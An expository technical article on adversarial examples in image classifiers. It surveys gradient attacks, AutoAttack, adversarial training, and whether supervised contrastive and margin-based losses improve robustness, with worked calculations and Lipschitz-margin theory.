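# Supervised contrastive and margin-based losses as a defence against adversarial examples in image classifiers

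## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". It can be right on nearly all ordinary photographs and still mislabel one that someone has altered by an amount too small to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named such images adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and researchers have since published hundreds of classifiers meant to withstand them. One family of defences changes the loss, the number that training minimises. Supervised contrastive and margin-based losses train a network to place images of the same class close together in its internal representation and images of different classes far apart. Many papers report that networks trained this way are harder to fool, but the strength of this evidence depends on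 the attack used to test them.

### From pixels to a label

Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, write a classifier as two functions applied in turn, $h(g(x))$. The encoder $g$ turns an image $x$ into a feature vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers (512 in ResNet-18, a small network common in this literature). The linear layer $h$ then computes one score per class, called a logit:

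$$z_k = w_k \cdot g(x) + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the learned weights and offset for class $k$, and the classifier returns the class with the highest logit. Because $h$ is linear, the boundary between two classes is flat in feature space, but the encoder can give it a complicated shape in image space.

Standard training minimises the cross-entropy loss. A function called softmax first turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y$:

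$$CE = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

If a classifier gives three classes logits of 4, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct, that class has a probability of 0.84 and the cross-entropy loss is 0.17. Doubling all three logits raises the probability to 0.98 and lowers the loss to 0.02 without changing the decision. Training can therefore lower the loss on images the model already classifies correctly just by scaling up the logits. The loss is low for any arrangement of features that gives the correct logit a wide lead, because cross-entropy lacks the comparison between features of different images that contrastive losses add.

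### Budgets, accuracy and access

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. The definition starts with an image $x$ that the classifier correctly labels as $c$. Given a distance $d$ and a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, an adversarial example for $x$ is a valid image $z$ with $d(x, z) \le \varepsilon$ that the classifier labels as something other than $c$.

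Researchers usually measure the size of an adversarial change with one of two distances. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The standard test sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32×32 colour photographs in ten and a hundred classes, so each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Computers store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range. If the attacker uses the full allowance on every value, the change has an L2 length of (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74.

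The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, well below that, but the attacker can choose how to distribute it across the image. On the 0–255 scale, the attacker could change every value by little more than 2 steps or a single value by 127.

Every budget rests on the assumption that changes within it leave the image's true class unchanged. This assumption fails for large budgets. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey.

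Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a specified attack and budget. An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so robust accuracy under any one attack is only an upper bound on the share of images that the classifier gets right under every change within the budget.

Measured robustness also depends on the attacker's access. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the weights, and can compute gradients through the network. A black-box attacker can only send images to the classifier and read its outputs, or craft adversarial examples on another network and try them on the target. These examples often transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made for one network also caused errors in networks with different layers or different training images. Still, transfer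 attacks are weaker. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack and reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images. A white-box attack of seven gradient steps cut that to 50.0%. When they computed the same attack on an independently trained copy, the original network's accuracy was 64.2%, and when they computed it on a copy trained only with unaltered images, it was 86.0%. Testing a defence only with transfer attacks can therefore make it look almost immune when it is not.

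### Gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how fast the loss rises as each value in the image increases. The attacker changes the image while the weights θ stay fixed. Suppose three values are 120, 200 and 3 on the 0–255 scale, with gradients 0.7, −0.02 and −1.3. With a budget of 8, FGSM moves them to 128, 192 and −5, and the attacker then raises the last to 0 to keep the image valid. The second value moves as far as the first despite its tiny gradient because FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient.

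If the loss were exactly linear around $x$, FGSM would be the best possible attack within an L-infinity budget. It would raise the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. For a CIFAR image with ε = 8/255, that is about 96 times the average absolute gradient, so thousands of invisible changes to pixel values add up to a large change in the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence that networks are too linear to resist it. In one of their tests, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

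Real losses curve, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π is projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. With α = 2, the three values above go first to 122, 198 and 1. If the gradient of the second then turns positive, the next step gives 124, 200 and 0. The first value reaches 128 after four steps if its gradient stays positive, and projection then keeps it there. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can restart from several such points and keep the best result. Their defended CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 56.1% of test images under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

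*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the C&W attack, which searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier give a wrong label. Its objective compares the logit of the correct class with the highest logit among the wrong classes, without applying softmax. Other researchers often use only this objective and optimise it with PGD, so a "CW" row in a results table may refer to either procedure.

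### Adversarial training

PGD is also the core of the standard defence. Mądry and colleagues pose adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, for each batch, the training program runs PGD against the current weights (seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, for CIFAR-10), then updates the weights to classify the attacked images correctly.

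Adversarial training needs a strong inner attack. When Mądry and colleagues used FGSM with large perturbation budgets, the network learned to handle the narrow range of examples FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large enough, since small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduces TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Its loss is the cross-entropy on the clean image plus a penalty for the largest difference an attacker can cause between the network's predictions on the clean and perturbed images. The penalty's weight, written 1/λ, controls how much clean accuracy is traded for robustness.

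Adversarial training with seven attack steps needs seven extra forward and backward passes through the network for every weight update. Zhang and colleagues say it is typically more than ten times slower than standard training, but they also point to faster algorithms that remove most of the extra time.

### AutoAttack

PGD has settings that somebody must choose, and a poor choice flatters the defence. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take the choice away. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

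- APGD-CE, a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- targeted APGD-DLR, the same procedure with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary;
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

In its basic form, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the correct logit's lead over the largest other logit by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, then negates the result. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number therefore does not change the loss. For example, if the first logit listed is the correct one, the loss is −0.67 for the logits 4, 2 and 1 and also for 8, 4 and 2.

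An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks, because a single adversarial example within the budget shows that it is not safe. Using several attacks also matters in practice, since each one fails badly on some networks. For a defence by Xiao and colleagues with 79.28% clean accuracy, FAB did not lower the accuracy at all, while Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. All four together left 18.50%, against the 52.4% that Xiao and colleagues had reported. On a network by Atzmon and colleagues, APGD-CE left 79.67% and the full set 40.22%. The logits of that network were so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero almost everywhere. This is a case of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a network look more robust than it is. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective without changing any prediction.

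Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defences, excluding those with a random component. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8.

Measured robustness can vary widely between attacks, even for a sound defence. The table shows results for one CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained with TRADES, at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The AutoAttack figure comes from Croce and Hein, and the others come from Zhang and colleagues.

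| Attack | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 84.92% |
| C&W | 81.24% |
| DeepFool, an older boundary-seeking attack | 61.38% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% |

Running PGD for fifty times as many steps produced almost no new adversarial examples, but a more varied set of attacks lowered accuracy by another three points. The attack name in the C&W row can be misleading. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on the C&W objective against their own network, the result was within a point of their best attack.

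Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a single-author overview of evaluation practice, cites a later attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. An adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence under test, may be stronger still.

### The price in clean accuracy

Zhang and colleagues split the robust error rate into the share of images the classifier gets wrong and the share it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Pushing the boundary away from the data shrinks the second share and can enlarge the first. In their experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, increasing the TRADES weight 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.53% to 50.64% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%.

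*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found the same loss of clean accuracy across RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It compared the leaderboard's models with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture. The defended models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Around half of the comparisons use a similar architecture because nobody has published a figure for the exact one; with exact matches only, the gaps are 7.9 and 14.0 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-100 model reaches 75.13% and 44.78%, so the attack makes it misclassify about 30 in every 100 test images, on top of the 25 it gets wrong unaltered. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

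Robustness may not have to reduce accuracy this much. Park and colleagues measured the L-infinity distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes and found that even the closest pair lay 0.211 apart, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. A classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust on these images at that budget. They attribute the lost accuracy to existing training methods, which leave some images closer in feature space to another class than to their own.

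If that diagnosis is right, a loss that rearranges the features ought to help. The stronger claim in the literature is that such a loss can replace adversarial training, so that a network trained on unaltered images with a contrastive or margin-based loss should resist attack while needing about as much computation as standard training. The weaker claim is that the loss helps when added to adversarial training. Park and colleagues take this second approach and report clean accuracy 1.86 points below ordinary cross-entropy training on CIFAR-10 and 8.91 points below it on CIFAR-100. Both claims need to be tested by measuring how much of the reported robust accuracy remains under attacks stronger than those in the original evaluation.

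## How supervised contrastive and margin-based losses arrange features

A contrastive loss compares each image with the others in its training batch. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak et al., 2020) introduced SupCon, the usual form of this loss when every training image has a label.

### The supervised contrastive loss

The training program makes two randomly altered copies, or views, of each image in a batch, using operations such as flipping, rotating and shifting the colours. The encoder turns each view into a feature vector, and a small network called the projection head maps that vector to a shorter one, the embedding. Khosla and colleagues reduce the 2,048 features to 128 numbers and scale every embedding to length 1. The dot product of two embeddings is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles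 and −1 if they are opposite.

Every view takes a turn as the anchor. Its positives are all other views with the same label, including the second view of the same image, and its negatives are the views of every other class. With $u_i$ for the anchor's embedding, $P(i)$ for its positives and $A(i)$ for everything in the batch except the anchor, the loss is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u_p / \tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(u_i \cdot u_a / \tau)}$$

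Each fraction is a softmax, as in cross-entropy, with images in place of classes. It gives one positive's share of the anchor's total similarity to the batch. The loss falls when a positive moves towards the anchor or a negative moves away. Because the denominator also includes the other positives, the positives cannot all have shares near 1. The loss is lowest when they split the total equally, so it never goes below log |P(i)|. An anchor in the largest ImageNet batches that Khosla and colleagues used has 13 positives on average, which gives a minimum of about 2.56.

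The temperature τ sets how strongly the nearest images dominate the loss. A negative with similarity 0.3 counts 148 times as much in the denominator as one with similarity −0.2 when τ = 0.1, but only 1.6 times as much when τ = 1. Khosla and colleagues got their best accuracy at τ = 0.1 and found that tuning the temperature could add nearly three points, though extremely low values made training numerically unstable.

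Accuracy also depends on where the sum over positives sits. On ImageNet, the loss reached 78.7% accuracy with the sum outside the logarithm, but 67.4% when the shares were averaged before taking the logarithm. Suppose an anchor has two positives, at similarities 0.9 and 0.1, and no negatives nearby. At τ = 0.1 the near positive makes up almost the whole total, so the loss with the sum inside is already at its minimum of 0.69, and the far positive hardly affects it. The loss is 4.0 with the sum outside, because the far positive has its own logarithm.

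Jeong and Hero (2025), in *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning*, rewrite the loss in a form that makes its effect easier to see:

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{\tau}\, u_i \cdot \bar{u}_{P(i)} + \log \sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(u_i \cdot u_a / \tau)$$

The first term pulls the anchor towards $\bar{u}_{P(i)}$, the average of its positives, and the second pushes it away from every other sample in the batch, including those of its own class.

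### Why hard pairs dominate the gradient

Let $q_{ia}$ be the softmax share of image $a$ for anchor $i$. Khosla and colleagues derive the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial u_i} = \frac{1}{\tau} \left[ \sum_{p \in P(i)} \left( q_{ip} - \frac{1}{|P(i)|} \right) u_p + \sum_{n \in N(i)} q_{in}\, u_n \right]$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of negatives. Training moves the embedding against this gradient, so each negative pushes the anchor away in proportion to its share. A negative close to the anchor pushes hard and a distant one barely at all. A positive pulls for as long as its share is below 1/|P(i)|.

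Scaling embeddings to length 1 has a further effect. Only the part of a push perpendicular to the anchor can turn it, and for a pair with similarity $s$ that part has length $\sqrt{1-s^2}$. This length is 0 for a positive that already points the same way as the anchor and 1 for a positive at right angles to it. Together, the two effects concentrate training on hard pairs, meaning positives that are still far away and negatives that are too close. Very hard negatives are an exception, which Khosla and colleagues do not discuss at length. At similarity 0.95, the perpendicular part has length only 0.31, although the negative's softmax share will usually be large.

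Adding negatives to the batch strengthens the pull on hard positives, which is one reason SupCon benefits from large batches. Khosla and colleagues used batches of up to 6,144 images, though they say 2,048 is enough for most purposes. They also found that more positives help, with ImageNet accuracy rising from 69.3% with one positive per anchor to 76.6% with three and 78.5% with no limit.

### From embeddings to a classifier

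SupCon trains an encoder, which needs a final layer to classify images. Khosla and colleagues train the two in separate stages. They first train the encoder and projection head with SupCon, for 350 passes through the data on most networks, then discard the head and freeze the encoder. They then train a linear layer on the frozen features with cross-entropy, in as few as 10 further passes. Training this layer alongside the encoder, without letting its gradients flow back into the encoder, gives about the same results.

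A joint recipe lets both losses shape the encoder. Wang, Nayyem and Rakin (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning*, minimise

$$L_{total} = \alpha L_{contrastive} + \beta L_{CE}$$

with both weights at 0.5. They use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with a projection head that outputs 64 numbers. They start from a network already trained with cross-entropy and refine it with the combined loss.

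In both recipes, the contrastive loss is applied to the head's output, while the linear layer draws its decision boundaries in the encoder's feature space. A neat arrangement of the head's outputs is therefore only indirect evidence about the features, since the head may have produced part of that arrangement. The classifier under attack consists of only the encoder and the linear layer.

SupCon improves ordinary accuracy a little. With a ResNet-50, Khosla and colleagues report 96.0% on CIFAR-10, against 95.0% for cross-entropy, and 76.5% on CIFAR-100, against 75.3%. They also report better robustness to noise, blur, JPEG compression and similar damage, which, unlike adversarial examples, is not computed to fool a particular network. That gain was also small. The ResNet-50's mean corruption error fell from 68.6 to 67.2, on a scale where an old reference network scores 100.

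### Triplet and threshold losses

Margin-based losses are older than SupCon and penalise a pair only until it reaches a set target. The triplet loss takes one anchor $a$, one positive $p$ and one negative $n$:

$$L_{triplet} = \max\left(0,\; \|u_a - u_p\|^2 - \|u_a - u_n\|^2 + m\right)$$

The triplet loss reaches zero once the negative's squared distance from the anchor exceeds the positive's by at least the margin $m$. For embeddings of length 1, squared distance is $2 - 2s$, where $s$ is cosine similarity, so with a margin of 0.2 the loss is zero when the positive's similarity to the anchor exceeds the negative's by at least 0.1. Many triplets soon meet this condition and no longer change the network's weights, so training requires a search for hard triplets, which takes a lot of computation.

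With a single positive and a single negative, SupCon becomes $\log(1 + e^{(s_n - s_p)/\tau})$. Khosla and colleagues approximate this expression as a triplet loss with margin 2τ. Their derivation uses one approximation that holds when the positive is much closer to the anchor than the negative is, and another that holds when the two are about equally close. Because these conditions conflict, the margin of 2τ is better taken as an analogy than as an equivalence. The triplet loss also stops exactly at zero, whereas SupCon keeps falling as the gap between $s_p$ and $s_n$ widens.

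Wang and colleagues propose a loss that sets separate thresholds for positives and negatives. With $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between two embeddings, each anchor contributes

$$L_i = \frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \max(0,\, m_p - s_{ip}) + \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{n \in N(i)} \max(0,\, s_{in} - m_n)$$

They set $m_p$ to 0.5 and $m_n$ to 0.1, so a positive adds to the loss only while its similarity is below 0.5, and a negative only while its similarity is above 0.1.

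Wang and colleagues write that the first term ensures tight clustering within classes, but its threshold of $m_p = 0.5$ is loose. Since 0.5 is the cosine of 60 degrees, the loss can fall to zero while features from the same class are still up to 60 degrees apart, as long as features from different classes are at least 84 degrees apart. Raising $m_p$ would tighten the clusters. Wang and colleagues say they chose both thresholds by tuning.

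This loss also lacks SupCon's emphasis on hard pairs. Every negative over the threshold pushes with the same force, however close it is to the anchor, and averaging over the negatives dilutes that force. In a random batch of 128 CIFAR-100 images, an anchor has about 126 negatives, so one very close image gets about 1/126 of the weight, whereas under SupCon it could account for most of the total push.

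### One anchor worked by hand

If an anchor has one positive at similarity 0.6 and two negatives at 0.3 and −0.2, and τ is 0.1, the three exponentials are $e^6$ = 403.4, $e^3$ = 20.1 and $e^{-2}$ = 0.1, which add up to 423.6. The positive's share of the sum is 0.952, so the SupCon loss is −log 0.952, or about 0.049. With one positive, the lowest possible loss is close to zero, so this anchor's loss is already near its minimum.

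The positive is above 0.5, so it adds nothing to the threshold loss. The first negative exceeds the threshold for negatives by 0.2 and the second is below it, so their average loss is 0.1. The triplet loss with a margin of 0.2 is zero for either negative.

The values 0.049 and 0.1 are on different scales, so the gradients are fairer to compare. The threshold loss changes by 0.5 per unit of similarity for the first negative and does not change with the second. SupCon changes by 0.47 for the first negative, but Khosla and colleagues multiply the loss by τ to keep training stable, which reduces that figure to 0.047. The threshold loss then pushes about ten times as hard on the first negative, which SupCon treats as almost far enough away.

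Moving the images around shows a deeper difference between the two losses.

| Positive | Negatives | SupCon | Threshold loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 and −0.2 | 0.049 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 and −0.2 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 and −0.2 | 0.007 | 0 |

SupCon depends only on the differences between similarities, so raising all three similarities by 0.3 leaves the loss unchanged, even though the first negative is then only 53 degrees from the anchor. Moving the positive closer can also offset a close negative. This is not possible with the threshold loss, because each pair must meet its own target. Once every pair has met its target, the threshold loss has no further effect on the encoder.

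### The arrangement at the minimum

Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, derived how embeddings would be arranged if training reached the minimum of the SupCon loss. All images of a class collapse to a single point, and the points of the different classes form a regular simplex, in which all vectors have the same length, they sum to zero, and every pair has the same similarity. For K classes and embeddings of length 1, that similarity is −1/(K − 1). Two classes are at opposite points, and three are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart. The angle between classes falls to 96.4 degrees with ten classes and 90.6 degrees with a hundred.

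The best arrangement of features for a batch depends on how many images of each class the batch contains, so no arrangement is best for every batch. Graf and colleagues therefore sum the loss over all possible batches and prove that the total is smallest when each class's features have collapsed to a single point and all the features together average to zero.

They assume that all classes have the same number of training images and that the encoder can place each image's embedding wherever on the sphere the loss is lowest, ignoring any limits the network imposes. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves the same result for a related loss, again by minimising over all possible functions from images to embeddings.

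A simplex of K classes also requires at least K − 1 dimensions. The 64-dimensional embeddings of Wang and colleagues can hold a simplex of at most 65 classes, and CIFAR-100 has 100. Khosla and colleagues' 128-dimensional embeddings can hold at most 129, far fewer than ImageNet's 1,000. The threshold loss can still reach zero in 64 dimensions, because placing the 100 classes at the two ends of 50 perpendicular axes keeps all similarities between classes at or below zero.

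Real training gets close to the simplex when the feature space has enough dimensions to hold it. Graf and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SupCon and measured a loss of 824.731 after 100,000 steps and 824.523 after 500,000, against a theoretical minimum of 824.487. Progress is slow at the end because the loss changes little near its minimum. For an anchor with 20 positives and 180 negatives from nine other classes, with τ = 0.1, the loss is 2.996 under perfect collapse and a perfect simplex. It is only 3.004 when images of the same class are still about 46 degrees apart and those of different classes are at right angles, so a low SupCon loss is weak evidence of tight clusters.

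The network's design can also limit the angles between features. A standard ResNet ends with an operation that sets negative values to zero, so its feature vectors cannot be more than 90 degrees apart. This rules out the 96.4-degree separation of a ten-class simplex but makes almost no difference with a hundred classes. The limit applies to the features that the final linear layer uses, regardless of any projection head that follows.

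Cross-entropy has the same optimum as SupCon. Graf and colleagues prove that if the length of the feature vectors is bounded, cross-entropy is lowest when each class collapses to its own corner of a regular simplex and the final layer's weight vectors point at those corners. This weakens the common argument that contrastive losses make a network robust by collapsing classes and spacing them equally, because cross-entropy trained for long enough should then make it robust too. Any advantage of SupCon has to come from how training approaches the optimum and how close it gets.

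In the CIFAR experiments of Graf and colleagues, SupCon grouped each class's features more tightly and spaced the classes more evenly than cross-entropy did. With data augmentation, it also had the lowest test error, 5.7% on CIFAR-10 and 24.9% on CIFAR-100. Two cross-entropy networks, one with its final weights fixed in a simplex before training, had errors of 6.2% to 6.3% and 26.3% to 27.0%. When Graf and colleagues randomly changed more of the training labels, the number of steps needed to fit them grew roughly in proportion under cross-entropy and much faster under SupCon. On CIFAR-10, SupCon could no longer fit the training set perfectly once more than 80% of the labels were corrupted.

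### Class collapse and attempts to prevent it

If an encoder maps all dogs to one point, its output no longer distinguishes a poodle from a terrier. In *Perfectly Balanced*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) study this loss of detail by training an encoder on broad classes, then using a simple classifier to tell the subclasses apart from the encoder's output. They prove that if the encoder maps each class to a single point, the error on this task approaches its maximum as the amount of data grows.

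Graf and colleagues' theorem covers only training images, so it doesn't show whether the features of new images also collapse. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) attributes the collapse of subclasses at test time largely to gradient descent, which tends to find simple solutions.

Spreading the images of a class out again does not by itself restore the lost detail. Chen and colleagues point out that swapping the embeddings of two images of the same class leaves the loss unchanged, so a class can be well spread while its subclasses are thoroughly mixed. In their illustration, two arrangements that are both spread out differ by 35.4 points on the subclass task. They add a loss term that separates images within a class and a second network that must reconstruct the image. This method beat SupCon by an average of 11.1 points on the subclass task across five datasets. They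 also report better "robustness", but they measure it as accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup of images, without any adversarial attack.

Researchers in several 2025 papers look for a moderate spread of features within each class. In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) mix a supervised contrastive loss with a self-supervised one, which treats only views of the same image as positives. They derive the exact combinations of mixing weight and temperature that prevent collapse. With ten classes, many images per class and a temperature of 0.5, the self-supervised loss needs at least 54.9% of the weight. Lower temperatures make collapse easier to avoid. At the usual 0.1, an even mix prevents it unless there are more than about 22,000 classes.

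They also show why more spread is not always better. For embeddings of length 1, the variance within classes and the variance between class averages add up to at most 1, so greater spread eventually reduces the separation between classes. They trained a ResNet-50 on a hundred ImageNet classes and tested its features on 11 other datasets:

| Weight of the self-supervised loss | Variance within classes | Average accuracy on other datasets |
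|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.00% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.06% |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.36% |
| 1 | 0.830 | 63.06% |

In this experiment, near-collapse caused a modest drop of about one point in transfer performance on new tasks, whereas dropping the supervised loss caused a drop of six. But Graf and colleagues found that tighter clusters went with lower test error on the classes a network was trained to recognise.

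Other variants change the loss itself. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compare each embedding with class averages computed from the batch, and relax the training target for images the network already classifies confidently. Their method reaches 78.29% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 76.57% for SupCon. Jeong and Hero add a term that keeps clusters from contracting too far, and gain about half a point on both CIFAR sets. *Enriching Knowledge Distillation with Intra-Class Contrastive Learning* (2025) aims to train a network whose outputs a second network can learn from. It spreads out the images within each class and uses a learnable margin to stop them crossing into another. None of these gains measures robustness to adversarial examples.

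### No term for changes to the pixels

SupCon, the triplet loss and the threshold loss are all computed from the embeddings of the images in the batch, and none includes a term for how far an embedding moves when an image's pixels change.

A toy example shows the effect of this omission. Suppose each image is a single number between 0 and 1, every class A training image is 0.2, and every class B training image is 0.8. One encoder maps all values below 0.5 to one point on the sphere and all others to the opposite point. Another does the same but switches at 0.21. Both collapse each class to a single point and space the classes perfectly, so both have the lowest possible SupCon loss and zero triplet and threshold losses. But an attacker has to change a class A image by 0.3 to fool the first encoder and by only 0.01 to fool the second.

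SupCon training provides some information about changed pixels, because the loss pulls random views of the same image together. But a flip or colour shift is a large, random change, while an attacker searches for the small change that does the most damage. Replacing the random views with attacked ones would be a form of adversarial training. TRADES includes the kind of penalty that SupCon lacks, for changes in the output under attack, but applies it to predictions instead of embeddings.

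Standard cross-entropy training has the same gap. Encoders trained with contrastive losses may still respond more smoothly to changes in the image, although the loss does not require it. Chen and colleagues considered the assumption that nearby inputs have nearby embeddings, because it would keep subclasses together, but it held poorly when they measured it on modern deep networks.

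## Theory: when distance between features protects an image

Well-spaced features protect an image only if an attacker cannot move the image's feature vector far. The Lipschitz constant L of an encoder is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. The feature margin m is the distance from an image's feature vector to the decision boundary. Any change to the image smaller than m/L is therefore guaranteed to leave the predicted class unchanged.

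### The margin-over-Lipschitz bound

Suppose an attacker adds a change δ to an image x. By the definition of L,

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\| \le L\,\|\delta\|$$

If δ is shorter than m/L, the right-hand side is smaller than m. The feature vector then moves by less than its distance to the boundary, so the decision stays the same.

With a linear final layer, m is easy to compute. The boundary between the correct class y and another class k lies where their logits are equal, and the distance to it is the logit gap divided by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors:

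$$m = \min_{k \ne y} \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|w_y - w_k\|}$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) use this form of the bound in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. They also prove a version for the whole network, in which an image is safe from any change smaller than its logit gap divided by the product of √2 and the network's Lipschitz constant. The √2 appears because one change can lower the correct logit and raise a wrong one at the same time.

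Contrastive losses increase the margin m but do not constrain the encoder's Lipschitz constant L. For example, if an encoder gives an image a margin of 0.5 and has L = 10, the image is safe from changes smaller than 0.05. If a second encoder gives it a margin of 1.0 but has L = 40, the guaranteed distance falls to 0.025, even though the second encoder's clusters look better in plots of the feature space.

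Pushing features apart can raise L. If two images of different classes lie a distance D apart and the encoder places their features a distance s apart, L must be at least s/D. A loss that separates two similar-looking images therefore makes the encoder steep somewhere between them. Doubling every feature vector doubles both m and L but adds no protection, so m is a poor measure of protection without L. SupCon fixes the scale of the projection head's output, but not of the encoder features that the linear layer uses.

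Even perfect clusters demand a very flat encoder. In the ten-class simplex, any two classes have similarity −1/9, so their points are √(2 + 2/9) ≈ 1.49 apart, and a boundary halfway between them leaves a margin of 0.745. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 length of up to 1.74. A guarantee at that budget then needs

$$L \le \frac{0.745}{1.74} \approx 0.43$$

The encoder would have to shrink every distance between images by more than half and still keep the classes 1.49 apart in feature space. The limit is looser for the usual L2 budget of 0.5, where the encoder can stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.49.

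The limit of 0.43 is stricter than necessary against an L-infinity attacker, because it also covers changes of length 1.74 concentrated on a few pixels. If changes to the image are measured by their largest entry instead, the limit is 0.745 ÷ (8/255), or about 24 units of feature distance per unit of L-infinity distance.

### Why a failed guarantee proves little

The bound is sufficient but not necessary. An image can be safe against perturbations much larger than m/L, because L is the encoder's steepest slope, which may occur far from any image an attacker could reach.

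In the single-number example, class A is at 0.2 and class B is at 0.8. Suppose the encoder now outputs −1 up to 0.495, rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.505, and stays there. The slope on the ramp is 200 and the margin is 1, so the bound guarantees protection only against changes smaller than 0.005. An attacker would have to move a class A image by 0.3 to reach the boundary, since the encoder is flat for almost the whole way. Only the slope within the attacker's budget around an image matters for that image, so a local Lipschitz constant, measured only within that region, gives a better guarantee. However, finding it exactly for a large network takes too much computation.

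The global constant is hard to compute too, so researchers usually replace it with an upper bound. When one layer feeds into the next, the Lipschitz constant of the pair is at most the product of their two constants. Sixteen layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.5 therefore give a bound of about 657, although there may be no change to an image that every layer stretches by the full factor.

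Tsuzuku and colleagues used a small network on 28×28-pixel images to measure by what factor each simplification understates the safe distance. The table lists the results.

| Simplification | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer limit in place of the global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global constant in place of the local one | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local bound in place of the smallest adversarial change found | 1.82 | 1.15 |

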